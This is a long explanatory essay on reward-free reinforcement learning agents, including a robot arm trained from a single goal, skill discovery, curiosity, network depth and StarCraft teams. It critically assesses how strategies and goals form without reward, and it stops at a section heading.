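# What reward-free agents show about how goals and strategies form in learned systems

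## What is a reward-free agent, and what does its designer leave unspecified?

A reward-free agent is a program that learns to act without a reward signal, the running score of task performance that most such programs learn from. It still has a training objective, a quantity that the learning algorithm increases or decreases. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which programs learn by trial and error, build these agents partly because good scoring rules are hard to write.

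In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) gave a simulated robot arm a single observation of the desired outcome, in which a block had been moved from one bin to another. The arm received no reward, even when it succeeded. In one training run it learned to push the block against the wall of its bin and flick it across. In another it learned to lift the block and drop it gently, and in a third it used either method depending on where the block started.

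A person specified where the block should end up, though not how the arm should move it there, so it is easy to read too much into this result.

### A maze with eight cells

*Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets out the standard vocabulary of the field, which a small maze can illustrate. The maze is a three-by-three grid with the centre cell blocked, so the eight open cells form a ring. An agent starts in the middle of the left side. Its *state* is the cell it occupies. Its *actions* are up, down, left and right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it is. A *policy* is the rule that gives the agent's action, or the probability of each action, in each state. Learning means changing the policy.

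A *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each action. Suppose the designer wants the agent in the middle cell of the right side, and pays 1 for every step it spends there and 0 for every other step. Later rewards usually count for less. With a *discount factor* of 0.9, a reward one step away is worth 0.9 of an immediate one, a reward two steps away 0.81, and so on. An agent that goes up, right, right and down arrives after four steps and can stay by pushing against the outer wall. Its discounted total is 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁵ + 0.9⁶ and so on for ever, which comes to 6.561. (An agent that started in the goal cell and stayed put would collect 10.)

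*State occupancy* describes the same behaviour without mentioning reward. It is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

occupancy of s = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(the agent is in s at step t), summed from t = 0

where γ is the discount factor. Pratticò, Novelli and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization*, offer a reading in plain words. Let the agent walk for a random number of steps, nine on average when γ is 0.9, and then freeze it. The occupancy of a cell is the chance of finding the agent there. For the agent above, that chance is 0.1 for the starting cell, 0.09, 0.081 and 0.0729 for the three cells along the top, and 0.6561 for the goal cell. The three cells along the bottom get nothing.

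The 0.6561 is the discounted total of 6.561 divided by ten, which follows from how the two objectives are related. Liu and colleagues define their arm's objective as maximising the occupancy of the goal state. They point out that when states are discrete, as in the maze, this is the same as maximising a reward of 1 at the goal. A designer can therefore remove the reward, keep the goal, and get the same best policies.

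Neither version of the objective determines the route. Going down, right, right and up also gives the goal cell 0.6561, and the two routes differ only in whether the agent travels along the top or the bottom. *AutoQD* (2025) states that, under standard assumptions, a policy and its occupancy (counted over states and actions together) determine each other, so this occupancy is a complete description of behaviour. The maze's designer fixed one entry in that description and left the others to training.

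### Leaving out the reward, the goal or the strategy

From here on, *goal* means an outcome that a system's behaviour is organised to bring about, and *strategy* means the way the system brings it about. In the maze, the goal is reaching the right-hand cell, and the strategy is taking either the top or the bottom route.

Designers ordinarily leave the strategy open in reinforcement learning, with or without a reward. For example, a designer who rewards an agent for winning a game does not specify which moves it should make. The robot arm is unusual because it found a strategy with no feedback on whether it was making progress.

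An agent with no reward signal can still have a goal, though the standard formalism makes it easy to confuse the two. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, explain that reinforcement learning normally represents an agent's goal by a reward function. They argue that the reward numbers are only a notation for a ranking of policies from better to worse. Two different reward functions can express the same ranking. They also report a theorem that, in any finite environment of the usual kind, there is some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable that no ordinary reward function can express. If some goals cannot be expressed as rewards, the lack of a reward is weak evidence that an agent has no goal.

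A designer who wants to leave the goal unspecified needs an objective that names no outcome. Pratticò and colleagues use one that favours even coverage. In a maze with separate cells, it amounts to minimising the sum of the squared occupancies. An agent that walks to the right-hand cell and stays there scores 0.46 on this measure. An agent that walks round the ring for ever scores 0.13, close to the 0.125 of a perfectly even spread. Training on this objective would favour the laps by a wide margin, although it specifies neither a target cell nor laps. Someone watching might well conclude that the agent's goal was to patrol the maze. It is much harder to settle whether the agent really has that goal, or whether "goal" is just a figure of speech, than to settle whether it walks in circles.

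The word "reward" can be confusing here because many methods that name no goal still train on a number that their inventors call a reward. Researchers usually address this by separating extrinsic from intrinsic rewards. *An information-theoretic perspective on intrinsic motivation in reinforcement learning* (Aubret, Matignon and Hassas, 2022) defines an extrinsic reward as one that an expert supplies for a particular task. *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning* (Belikov, 2026) calls a reward intrinsic when the agent can compute it from its own observations alone. *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space* (Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues, 2024) instead defines an intrinsic reward as one that depends on the agent's policy or on the probabilities of moving between states, so it can change as the agent learns, while an extrinsic reward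 stays fixed.

By that last definition, the reward of 1 in the goal cell is extrinsic. An agent with a fixed goal cell and no score counts as reward-free, even though its objective is equivalent to an extrinsic reward. An agent driven by curiosity has no task but collects rewards at every step. "Reward-free" is therefore best taken narrowly, to mean that training uses no reward signal for any task. The term leaves open whether the designer chose a goal.

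### Five kinds of training compared

How much a designer leaves unspecified varies considerably between methods. The robot arm learned by single-goal contrastive learning. In this method, a network learns a *representation*, a vector of numbers, for each pair of a state and an action, and another for each state that might follow. Training makes the vector of each state-action pair more similar to those of states that followed it in the agent's experience, and less similar to those of other states. The policy then favours actions whose state-action vectors are most similar to the goal's vector. The policy is *goal-conditioned*, meaning that it takes a description of a target state as an extra input.

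Skill discovery trains an agent without giving it a target. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) gave a policy a randomly drawn code at the start of each episode and trained a second network to guess the code from the states the agent visited. The policy scores well when the guess is right and the policy's actions are otherwise as random as possible. Each code comes to select a different behaviour, which researchers call a *skill*.

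*Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) tested curiosity-driven agents in 54 games and simulations. The agents were rewarded for surprise, measured as the error a learned model made in predicting what the agent would observe next. Burda and colleagues withheld the game score. They also withheld the signal that an episode had ended, because it can leak information about the score. In the game Breakout, they note, a simple reward for staying alive is enough to produce a high score.

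Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues study entropy-seeking agents, which maximise the unpredictability of their own future actions and of the states that follow. A language model in pretraining, its first phase of training, instead learns to predict how a document continues, as *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) describes. Nobody gives it goals to pursue, but it cannot continue a story about two colleagues competing for a job very well without some representation of what each of them wants.

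| Training method | Example | What the designer specifies | What the designer leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-goal contrastive learning | Liu and colleagues | One goal state; a rule for learning which states tend to follow which actions | The strategy |
| Skill discovery | Eysenbach and colleagues | Skills that an observer can tell apart by the states visited, with actions as random as possible | Which behaviours the skills turn out to be, and what they are good for |
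| Curiosity | Burda and colleagues | Reward for prediction error, measured in an encoding that the designer picks | The goal and the strategy |
| Entropy-seeking | Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues | Discounted entropy of future actions and states, and the weight on each | The goal and the strategy |
| Language-model pretraining | Marks and colleagues | A body of text, and the task of predicting what comes next | How the model predicts, which characters it learns to simulate, and whether it has any goals of its own |

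Of the five methods, only single-goal contrastive learning has the designer specify an outcome in the agent's world. This makes it the best of the five for studying how strategies form, but the worst for studying where goals come from.

### Seeds, and the word "emergent"

The runs that taught the robot arm to flick and to lift used the same algorithm and goal but different *random seeds*, the numbers that fix the chance elements of a training run, such as the network's starting values. The seed can also matter when agents are trained with ordinary rewards. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment in which Henderson and others trained five well-known algorithms on six simulated control tasks. They held every setting fixed except the seed and got learning curves that did not overlap. Eysenbach and colleagues, however, found that changing the seed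 made no noticeable difference to the skills their reward-free method learned.

An early accident can have a lasting effect by steering what the agent practises next, a pattern that *From Optimal Policies to Individual Differences* (2026) describes as path-dependent. In the maze, an agent that first happens to reach the goal cell by the top route will have more experience of that route to learn from.

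Researchers often call the flick and the lift "emergent", a word with at least two meanings in machine learning. In work on language models, an emergent ability is commonly one that larger models have and smaller ones lack, a definition cited in *Solve Layerwise Linear Models First to Understand Neural Dynamical Phenomena* (2025). For reward-free agents, the relevant meaning is that the designer did not describe the behaviour. This is closer to the meaning in *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025), which observes that people seldom call engineered systems emergent, since their makers design or train them to produce a target behaviour.

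Nobody asked for the flick, but it still has causes. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed the algorithm behind the robot arm and showed that, under an assumption about how its representations line up, it maximises an *implicit reward*. The agent's own representations define this reward, which nobody supplied.

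### Three inferences

Results like these invite three inferences, each bolder than the last:

1. Strategies can form without reward.
2. Goals can form that nobody specified.
3. Capable AI systems will therefore acquire goals that nobody chose.

The claim about strategies is that they can form without reward, so one sound case is enough to establish it. In such a case, the training process contains no reward signal, and the agent reliably brings about an outcome by a method the designer did not describe. The robot arm seems to be such a case. Belikov discusses several ways in which intrinsic objectives can give disappointing results. For instance, an agent that seeks out states with many possible next states may settle in one small area and shuffle about there. Such failures show that strategies do not always form, but they do not count against the claim that they can.

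The robot arm can't support the claim about goals, because its designers gave it the goal. The evidence has to come from agents whose designers specified no outcome, and it has to show more than purposeful-looking behaviour. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues report that their agents' behaviour looks "genuinely goal-directed" to the human eye, but the laps round the maze might look that way too. Neither appearance shows that the behaviour is organised around an outcome and would change if the outcome moved. Psychologists test this in rats by moving the water in a maze the animal has already learned, which Abel and Ho cite as a way of telling goals from habits. Watching an agent is enough to identify its strategy, but identifying a goal requires an experiment on the agent and an argument that the training objective didn't already include that goal in different terms.

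The claim about capable AI systems needs all of that and more. It uses "will" where the evidence so far could at best support "can", so it needs evidence of how often unchosen goals form and under what conditions. It also needs a reason to think that small simulated agents are a guide to systems trained quite differently. The robot arm learned from the consequences of its own movements. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (2026) points out that standard pretraining teaches a language model how text continues but does not directly train it on what an action does to the world. Developers then train the model further by reinforcing the responses they prefer, so the finished assistant is not a reward-free agent. Marks and colleagues leave open whether such a system has any agency beyond the character it has learned to play. A companion piece, Anthropic's *persona selection model*,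 raises but does not answer the question of whether this later training adds goals beyond producing plausible text.

Evidence from language-model agents is suggestive but easy to overrate. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) left thirteen copies of an AI coding agent on a simulated island for thirty hours each with no assigned task. The copies built towers, drew patterns and ran experiments, and their histories diverged even though they started from identical conditions. But the agents lacked an assigned task only during the run. Their underlying model had already been trained, and their starting files described them as curious and easily bored.

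*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reports that an agent took a different path to its target when a key was present, even though the key opened nothing and earned no reward. Nobody chose this attraction to keys. It may be only an association left over from text about games, where keys usually open something, and the changed path alone is not enough to tell such an association from a goal.

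## What did agents learn when given one goal and no reward?

The claim that strategies can form without reward has better evidence than the two bolder claims. Most of it comes from Benjamin Eysenbach's research group at Princeton University, whose simulated agents have learned to put lids on boxes, vault over walls and win battles in the game StarCraft without a reward signal. A person chose the goal in each case, so the experiments are evidence about how an agent finds a method and what affects its choice.

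### How the single-goal algorithm works

The robot arm's algorithm is a small change to contrastive reinforcement learning, which Eysenbach and three co-authors published in 2022. In the older method, a person supplies a range of goals, some easy and some hard, and the agent practises on all of them. Liu and colleagues supplied only the hard one. Their algorithm has an *actor*, which is the policy, and a *critic*, which scores actions. It repeats three steps:

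1. Run one episode with the hard goal as the actor's target, and add everything that happened to a store of past experience.
2. Train the critic to recognise which states really followed a given action.
3. Train the actor to choose actions that the critic scores highly, using many different goals.

The critic learns from a matching exercise. The algorithm picks a state and an action from the store, then a state that the agent reached a random number of steps later. It mixes this true future with states from other moments, and the critic has to pick out the true one. One network turns the state and action into a vector φ(s, a) of 64 numbers. Another turns a candidate future state g into a vector ψ(g) of the same length. The critic's score is the dot product of the two, which means multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results:

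score(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

Training raises this quantity, averaged over many examples:

log [ exp(score of the true future) ÷ sum of exp(score) over all the candidates ]

The fraction is the probability that the critic gives to the right answer. With four candidates and equal scores, it is 0.25. If the true future scores 2 and the other three score 0, it rises to 0.71. (A small penalty also stops all the scores from drifting up or down together.)

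A well-trained critic's score has a definite meaning:

φ(s, a) · ψ(g) = log Q(s, a, g) − log ρ(g)

Here Q is the occupancy of g after taking action a in state s, and ρ(g) is how common g is across the agent's experience. An action that makes g four times as likely as usual scores log 4, or about 1.39. Since ρ(g) doesn't depend on the action, the action with the highest score is also the one that leads to g most reliably.

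The actor trains on states that the agent has reached. If the arm knocks the block onto the floor, the episode fails at the assigned task but is still a useful example of how to knock a block onto the floor. The "single goal" in the algorithm's name refers only to the actor's target while it gathers experience.

It is not obvious that this should work. Until the arm first reaches the hard goal, that goal never appears among the true futures, so the arm's experience does not determine the critic's scores for it. Liu and colleagues expected those scores to be "bogus". They also saw nothing in the algorithm that would drive the arm to explore. In *Without feedback, AI systems learn to explore*, an article for the university, Schwarz (2025) quotes Liu as saying that the approach "seems like a stupid idea".

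As in the maze, the agent's objective is to occupy the goal state, which in the maze was equivalent to a reward of 1 at the goal. A simulated arm moves through continuous space and never lands on exactly the goal state, so the equivalent reward is the probability density of reaching the goal on the next step. The researchers took their goals from an existing benchmark, in which each goal is a state where the task is complete, such as a peg in its hole.

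### Four tasks that luck does not solve

Liu and colleagues tested the algorithm on three robot-arm tasks and one maze, using five random seeds per task. They counted an episode as a success if the agent came close enough to the goal at least once. To see how hard the tasks were, they also ran a policy that chose actions uniformly at random, and it never succeeded.

| Task | Episodes without success, random policy | Average trials to first success, single-goal agent |
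|---|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 600,000 | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 600,000 | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg into a hole | 600,000 | 15,895 |
| Cross a spiral maze | 400,000 | 11,724 |

On every task, the single-goal agent first succeeded within 3% of the number of episodes that the random policy ran without any success. A random policy is a weak baseline, since an arm that picks each movement independently mostly jitters. But the comparison does rule out the simplest explanation, that the arm reached the goal by chance and then learned to repeat what it had done, so something moved the arm towards the goal before it had ever reached it.

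### What the arm learned before its first success

Liu and colleagues saved copies of the policy at regular intervals during training and watched each one act. In all three robot tasks, the arm first learned to move its hand to different places, then to nudge and slide the object, and later to pick it up. These skills appeared before the arm had ever completed its task.

The order is unsurprising, since an arm has to reach a block before it can push it and close its gripper before it can lift anything. It is more interesting that the arm got past reaching at all without rewards. A designer who used them would normally have given the arm a reward for touching the block and a larger one for lifting it.

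The arm also did things that didn't obviously help. It punched the box lid and flipped it over, pushed the block far away in a random direction, and knocked the peg against the side of the box. Liu called the behaviour "almost childlike" and told Schwarz about a video in which the arm dropped the block and then hit it into the box as if playing table tennis. Eysenbach was more careful, saying that he was no child psychologist and that the resemblance was structural.

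"Play" is an observer's word, and it may undersell these episodes. The critic learns from whatever happens, so a punch that flips the lid supplies data about how lids move. The 2025 version of Liu and colleagues' paper includes some measurements that depend less on the eye of the person watching:

- The researchers divided the workspace into a grid and counted the new positions that the object visited. The count grew more slowly as the success rate rose. In the bin task, which took longest to master, it levelled off only near the end of training.
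- For the peg task, they compared one episode from each of the first ten saved copies, which were about 3,300 trials apart. Copies two to four behaved more distinctly from one another than copies eight to ten. The first success at this task came on average near the fifth copy, so the varied behaviour probably belongs mostly to the period before success.
- In the box task, they shifted one coordinate of the state slightly and measured how far the representation moved. It was more sensitive to the lid's position along the table early in training, and to the lid's height later on.
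- In the bin task, the critic's representations already marked the walls and floor of the bins before the first success.

The measurements are consistent with what the videos suggest, which is that the arm learns about its surroundings in stages and stops exploring once it can do the task. They don't show why it explores. Bastankhah and colleagues later traced the exploration to the critic, whose training makes places the arm has visited without success look less like the goal.

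### Different methods and recovery from mistakes

The agents learned to solve the robot tasks with all five seeds, so the flick and the gentle lift are two ways of succeeding.

Later in training, the arm also learned to recover if it dropped the peg, bending down to grasp it again. Liu and colleagues tested this by moving the peg or the lid by up to five centimetres along each axis, at the start of an episode or partway through. The arm coped well with changes at the start and somewhat less well with changes partway through. In three of the four comparisons, it did better than an arm that had practised on a range of goals.

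When the researchers moved the peg, the arm went back for it. An arm that had learned a fixed sequence of movements would have carried on without the peg, so this recovery is evidence against that explanation of the result. However, the researchers did not move the goal, so the recovery is evidence only of a flexible strategy for an assigned goal.

### Did the missing reward help?

The most striking claim about these experiments is that the arm did better without guidance than other agents did with it. Liu and colleagues compared it with the older contrastive method, which used a human-designed list of goals from easy to hard, and with a method that automatically proposed subgoals halfway to the target. The other agents used soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm that learns from rewards. The researchers ran it with a *sparse* reward (1 near the goal and 0 elsewhere), with the same reward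 plus a technique that relabels failures as successes at reaching some other state, and with a *dense* reward that changes continuously as the agent makes progress.

The single-goal agent beat all the subgoal and reward-based agents. The subgoal method had some success in the spiral maze, the easiest of the four tasks, but otherwise these other agents rarely reached the goal.

The comparison with the list of goals is the most informative, because it changes only the goals used to gather experience. Adding easier goals made the agent worse at the hard one on all four tasks. When the researchers placed the goal close to the start in the spiral maze, the two versions learned equally fast and both solved the task within 500,000 steps, so the advantage of using only the hard goal seems to come from its difficulty.

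The comparison with dense rewards needs more caution. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that earlier researchers had solved these robot tasks with dense rewards, so such rewards don't prevent success. Their result covers only one reward-based algorithm with a limited amount of training. They did check that the agent's reward rose during training, which suggests that it was learning something, even though it didn't complete the task.

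Liu and colleagues suggest that the arm's apparent creativity may have arisen "because of the lack of human guidance", but their experiments don't test this. A test would need reward-trained agents that also succeed, so that the number of different methods each kind of agent finds could be compared. Their reward-trained agents almost never moved the block into the bin, so this comparison wasn't possible.

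### Taking the algorithm apart

Liu and colleagues found that the arm performed worse when they trained the actor only on the hard goal, instead of on the many states it normally practises on. This is evidence against the idea that the arm did well because it spent all its effort on the one goal that the researchers would grade it on. The normal agent could also reach many of the easier goals on the human-designed list, especially in the box and peg tasks, although nobody had ever set it those goals.

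The form of the critic mattered a great deal. The researchers replaced the dot product with a single network that takes the state, action and goal together and outputs a score. With this critic, the agent commanded only to reach the hard goal did worse than the one given a range of goals. So removing the reward and naming a goal only works if the algorithm also represents states in a particular way.

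The single-network critic needed so much memory that the researchers cut the batch size from 256 examples to 32. They did this for both agents, so the comparison between them is still fair, but neither can be compared as cleanly with the original results. In their 2024 preprint, Liu and colleagues wrote that the result suggests the representations "drive exploration". In the published version they wrote only that the representations could be important in driving it, and the weaker wording seems right.

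The researchers also gave the agent a goal in a maze that it could not reach. The agent appeared to head for the goal and got stuck on the way, leaving a fair number of states unvisited. The test was small, and the researchers judged it by looking at the paths, but it suggests that the agent's exploration is tied to its goal. An agent that sought out new places in general would have gone round the obstacle and kept exploring.

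### Deeper networks found different methods

The strategy an agent finds also depends on the size of its network. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) varied the number of layers in a contrastive agent from 4, which is typical in reinforcement learning, to 1,024. Unlike the robot arm, this agent had to reach goals from a range of positions, and its critic measured the distance between two vectors instead of taking their dot product. As with the arm, the agent learned without reward and people chose the goals.

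Wang and colleagues used ten simulated tasks and counted how many of the 1,000 steps in an episode the agent spent near its goal. Going from 4 layers to 64 raised the count on all ten:

- from 38 to 219 in a bin-picking task;
- from 215 to 387 for a four-legged robot in the hardest of its standard mazes;
- from 13 to 649 for a humanoid on open ground.

The largest ratio, more than a thousandfold, comes from a humanoid maze. It is less impressive than it sounds because the 4-layer agent spent almost no time near the goal. The 64-layer agent spent 59 steps there.

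In Princeton University's *Self-supervision unlocks depth scaling in reinforcement learning*, Wang and colleagues found that performance often jumped at a particular network depth, and the behaviour changed with it. With 4 layers, the humanoid fell over or threw itself towards the target, but with 16 it walked upright. In a U-shaped maze with a wall between the humanoid and its goal, a 64-layer agent struggled and collapsed, while a 256-layer agent folded its body forward and launched itself over the wall instead of walking round it. The researchers also saw humanoids sit on the wall and worm their way across.

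The flick and the lift came from seeds that differed by chance, whereas Wang and colleagues changed the depth on purpose and kept the kind of goal and the objective the same. A designer who had studied only the shallow agents would have had no reason to expect vaulting.

Depth helps an agent both explore more of the world and learn more from its experience, and each benefit depends on the other. Wang and colleagues separated the two effects by training three networks side by side. One acted in the world and stored its experience, while the other two, one deep and one shallow, learned only from that store. When the acting network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the acting network was shallow, both learners did badly because the stored experience covered too little of the world.

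Another experiment tested whether the agents could combine what they had learned. A four-legged robot trained only on journeys of up to 3 units, then had to make longer ones around a U-shaped maze. The 4-layer agent completed only the easiest journey, which was 4 units long, while the 64-layer agent sometimes completed the full 6. In a similar maze, the shallow critic gave high scores to places that were close to the goal in a straight line, even if a wall stood in between. The deep critic's scores followed the path around the wall.

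Adding layers helped little when agents learned from a fixed set of recorded data, and made some of them much worse. It did not improve the usual reward-based algorithms. It also made training slower, from about 3 hours with 4 layers to 134 hours with 1,024 in the U-shaped humanoid maze. On the two humanoid mazes, soft actor-critic with an ordinary reward learned faster at first, and the deep reward-free agent caught up only later. The vault is good evidence that unplanned strategies can form without reward, but not that the task required the reward to be absent.

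### Teams with a shared goal

*Self-Supervised Goal-Reaching Results in Multi-Agent Cooperation and Exploration* (Nimonkar, Shah and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to teams. Each agent uses a copy of the same policy and acts on what it can see. The critic learns how one agent's action relates to what the whole team later achieves. For battles in a simplified version of StarCraft, the researchers set the goal as zero total enemy health. They specified no tactics and gave no reward for damage along the way.

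They compared this method, Independent CRL, with two standard reward-based algorithms for teams, IPPO and MAPPO, which received a reward of 1 for a win and 0 otherwise. The figures are the best average win rates reached during training, over five seeds.

| Battle | Independent CRL | MAPPO | IPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 marines a side | 94% | 36% | 0% |
| 8 marines a side | 84% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 stalkers and 3 zealots a side | 95% | 0% | 0% |
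| 3 stalkers against 5 zealots | 95% | 0% | 0% |
| 6 hydralisks against 8 zealots | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Two algorithms designed for sparse rewards, MASER and LAGMA, did no better in the battle with two stalkers and three zealots, with win rates of 1% and 0%. Adding various kinds of random exploration to MAPPO produced no wins in that battle.

The zeros partly reflect how the comparison was set up. In the papers that introduced them, MASER and LAGMA received extra rewards for hurting enemies, and Nimonkar and colleagues removed these so that every method had the same information. The table shows that a team can learn from only a description of victory when the usual methods cannot, but it doesn't show that reward-trained teams play StarCraft badly. In a different set of battles with random starting positions and unit types, MAPPO ended up ahead with five units a side, and Independent CRL won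 more often with ten.

The tactics developed in stages, as the arm's skills had. In the battle with stalkers and zealots, the agents at first fled to the edge of the map and died there. Later they stood still and shot at the approaching enemy. By about 4 million steps they had learned to concentrate their fire on one target and to *kite*, which means retreating while shooting so that a short-range enemy can't get close. By 8 million steps, different types of unit had taken on different roles.

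Nimonkar and colleagues write that the agents had explored various strategies by 2 million steps, before seeing the goal state. This can't be true of every run, because in a separate comparison on the same battle they report an average win rate of 8% after 1 million steps. Some of the early tactics may well have formed without any experience of winning, but the more polished ones, such as kiting, appeared when at least some teams were already winning. The robot arm is a safer example of skills forming before success.

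The team experiments strengthen the case that the critic's form matters. When Nimonkar and colleagues replaced the two-network critic with a single network, the win rate after 8 million steps was 31%, compared with 82% for the original. The single network still learned, but more slowly and less consistently.

Defining the goal as zero enemy health could be seen as a hint, because it singles out the one feature of the battle that matters. So Nimonkar and colleagues gave the agents a complete description of one end state, in which every enemy was dead and all the other details came from an arbitrary moment in an earlier game. The agents won even more often than before. Taken literally, their goal was now to reproduce that exact state, including details irrelevant to winning, while the researchers only wanted the enemies dead. Win rates alone cannot show which of these two goals the agents were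 pursuing.

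## Why do these agents explore, and what are they actually pursuing?

The robot arm explored for thousands of episodes before it first reached its goal, and Grace Liu and colleagues said they did not understand why. Liu later studied the question with Mahsa Bastankhah and three others, and they concluded that the critic's representations act as a reward. In these representations, places the agent has not yet tried tend to resemble the goal, which draws the agent towards them. The resemblance fades as the agent visits them without reaching the goal.

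Bastankhah and colleagues derived this reward mathematically, reproduced the exploration in a model with no neural network, and altered the representations to see whether the agent's behaviour changed. Most of their evidence comes from mazes and a disk puzzle, and they have much less for the arm.

### The reward hidden in the actor's objective

The critic scores an action by how well its vector φ(s, a) matches the goal's vector ψ(g). The network that produces ψ(g) can produce a vector for any other state too, so it is possible to ask how much a given state looks like the goal:

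goal-similarity of s = ψ(s) · ψ(g)

Bastankhah and colleagues scale every vector to length 1, so goal-similarity is 1 when the two vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles, and −1 when they point in opposite directions, with other angles falling in between.

Their first theorem needs one assumption, which is that φ(s, a) equals the average of the vectors of the states that follow. This is roughly what contrastive training aims at. The rest is short:

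score(s, a, g) = φ(s, a) · ψ(g)

= the average of ψ(f) · ψ(g) over the future states f

= (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × E[ψ(sₜ) · ψ(g)], summed from t = 0

The second line holds because the dot product of an average is the average of the dot products. The third writes out that average, using the same discounting as state occupancy, where E is the expected value. Apart from the constant (1 − γ), the result is a discounted sum of rewards, where the reward is similarity to the goal. An actor that picks high-scoring actions therefore behaves like an ordinary reward-maximising agent that gets more reward in states that resemble the goal.

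Liu and colleagues worried that the critic's early scores would be "bogus". Before the first success, the scores are poor estimates of the chance of reaching the goal, but the actor still follows the differences between them.

The assumption is exactly true only in special cases. Bastankhah and colleagues prove it for training data made up of trajectories that share no states. They also consider vectors that have spread evenly over a sphere. In that case, the average future vector points in the same direction as φ(s, a) but is much shorter, at about 1.6% of its length when each vector has 64 numbers. Every action's score shrinks by the same factor, so their ranking stays the same.

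### Why failed paths become less attractive

If goal-similarity never changed, an agent could walk to the nearest goal-like spot and stay there. The second theorem explains why it moves on.

Bastankhah and colleagues consider an agent exploring a region that does not contain the goal. They hold the goal's vector fixed and start every other vector as a shared component pointing towards the goal, plus some random noise of its own. They prove that, with long vectors, large batches and small learning steps, training very probably ends with a goal-similarity of zero for every state in the data.

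This happens because of the critic's matching exercise. A component that all the vectors share adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help the critic identify the match. Suppose each vector has a component of 0.9 towards the goal. These components add 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 to every score, and a perfect match can add only another 0.19. With four candidates, the critic gives the right answer a probability of 0.29. If the vectors lose the shared component and use their full length to distinguish states, a perfect match scores 1, unrelated states score 0, and the probability rises to 0.48. As a side effect of this improvement, the vectors for places the agent has visited stop resembling the goal's vector.

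The effect on behaviour can be dramatic. When there are only a few possible actions, the best policy for the actor's objective chooses among them as follows:

probability of an action = exp(its score ÷ τ) ÷ sum of exp(score ÷ τ) over all the actions

The number τ is the *temperature*, and a lower temperature makes the choice less random. Imagine an agent at a fork with a temperature of 0.1. Going left scores 0.9 and going right scores 0.8, so the agent goes left about 73% of the time. It finds nothing there and receives no penalty, but training still lowers the score for left to 0.2. If the score for right is still 0.8, the agent now goes left about 0.25% of the time.

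The process reverses once the agent reaches the goal. The goal is then one of the states that actually followed those along the way, so training pulls those earlier states' vectors towards the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues could not guarantee this mathematically, but they saw it in their experiments. Their project page describes the increase in similarity as slight, though it is enough to mark a path from the start to the goal, which the agent then follows. This would explain why the arm explored less once it could do its task.

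### Gaps between the proof and the robot arm

The second theorem depends on normalisation, the step that scales each vector to length 1. In the proof, a training update leaves a vector's component towards the goal unchanged and lengthens the rest of the vector. Scaling the vector back to length 1 then shrinks that component.

The proof that goal-similarity falls requires normalised vectors, and Liu and colleagues did not normalise the arm's. Their small penalty on drifting scores may have had a similar effect, but the theorem does not cover it. So the best mathematical account of why the arm explores applies to a modified version of the arm's algorithm.

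The modification also limits the critic's scores. The dot product of two vectors of length 1 can't exceed 1, so a normalised critic that does not rescale its scores can't reach the correct score of 1.39 for an action that makes the goal four times as likely as usual. Researchers have nonetheless continued in this direction, as in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration* (2026), whose title refers to vectors that lie on a sphere, as normalised vectors do. If normalisation is what unlocks exploration, it is harder to explain why the original arm explored so well without it.

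Treating the goal vector as fixed is another simplification. A neural network uses the same weights for every state, so training on one state can shift the vectors of all the others, including the goal's. Bastankhah and colleagues consider the assumption realistic when the agent is far from the goal and the network is flexible enough. They also expect the network to extend the fall in similarity from visited states to their neighbours, so the agent doesn't have to visit every point in a continuous space. The two expectations are compatible if the goal is far away, but would be harder to reconcile if the goal were just behind a wall that the agent has thoroughly explored.

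The theorem also assumes that all the vectors start off in the same way and are trained together, whereas a real agent enters one room at a time. Bastankhah and colleagues acknowledge that entering rooms one by one breaks the theorem's symmetry, and they used simulations to check whether goal-similarity still fell.

### A puzzle with no neural network

The simulations used a simplified version of the algorithm. It stores a vector of 16 numbers for each state in a table and updates these vectors by the contrastive rule. It uses no neural network and is given in advance the state that each action leads to.

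One test was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three locations without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With three disks, there are 27 arrangements. The agent solved the puzzle without rewards or subgoals, and Bastankhah and colleagues tracked how often it visited each arrangement and how much that arrangement resembled the goal. Before the first success, the correlation became negative, meaning that the agent tended to visit arrangements more often if they looked less like the goal. After the agent found the goal, the correlation turned positive. The pattern also held with four and five disks.

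The researchers then replaced the vectors with a separate number for the similarity of each pair of states, and trained these numbers with the same contrastive objective. The agent needed roughly 100 times as many samples to find the goal, and even then its success rate stayed low.

If the similarity between each state and the goal is stored as a separate number, those numbers don't change until the agent reaches the goal, because no earlier training example contains it. If similarity is instead the dot product of two vectors, any change to a state's vector also changes its similarity to the goal. So when the critic learns to distinguish two arrangements that have nothing to do with the goal, it can also change how attractive both are to the agent.

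Bastankhah and colleagues conclude that the exploration comes from learning *low-rank* representations, meaning that a short vector for each state has to account for its similarity to all the others. Such representations can be learned without a neural network. That conclusion fits Liu and colleagues' finding that the robot arm did worse when they replaced its two-vector critic with a single network.

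The model is less convincing as an explanation of how exploration starts. Every state must resemble the goal at first so that it can lose that resemblance later. The researchers arranged this by giving all the states nearly identical vectors. They say untrained neural networks start out much the same way, because they have not yet learned to tell states apart.

### Searching for a goal that does not exist

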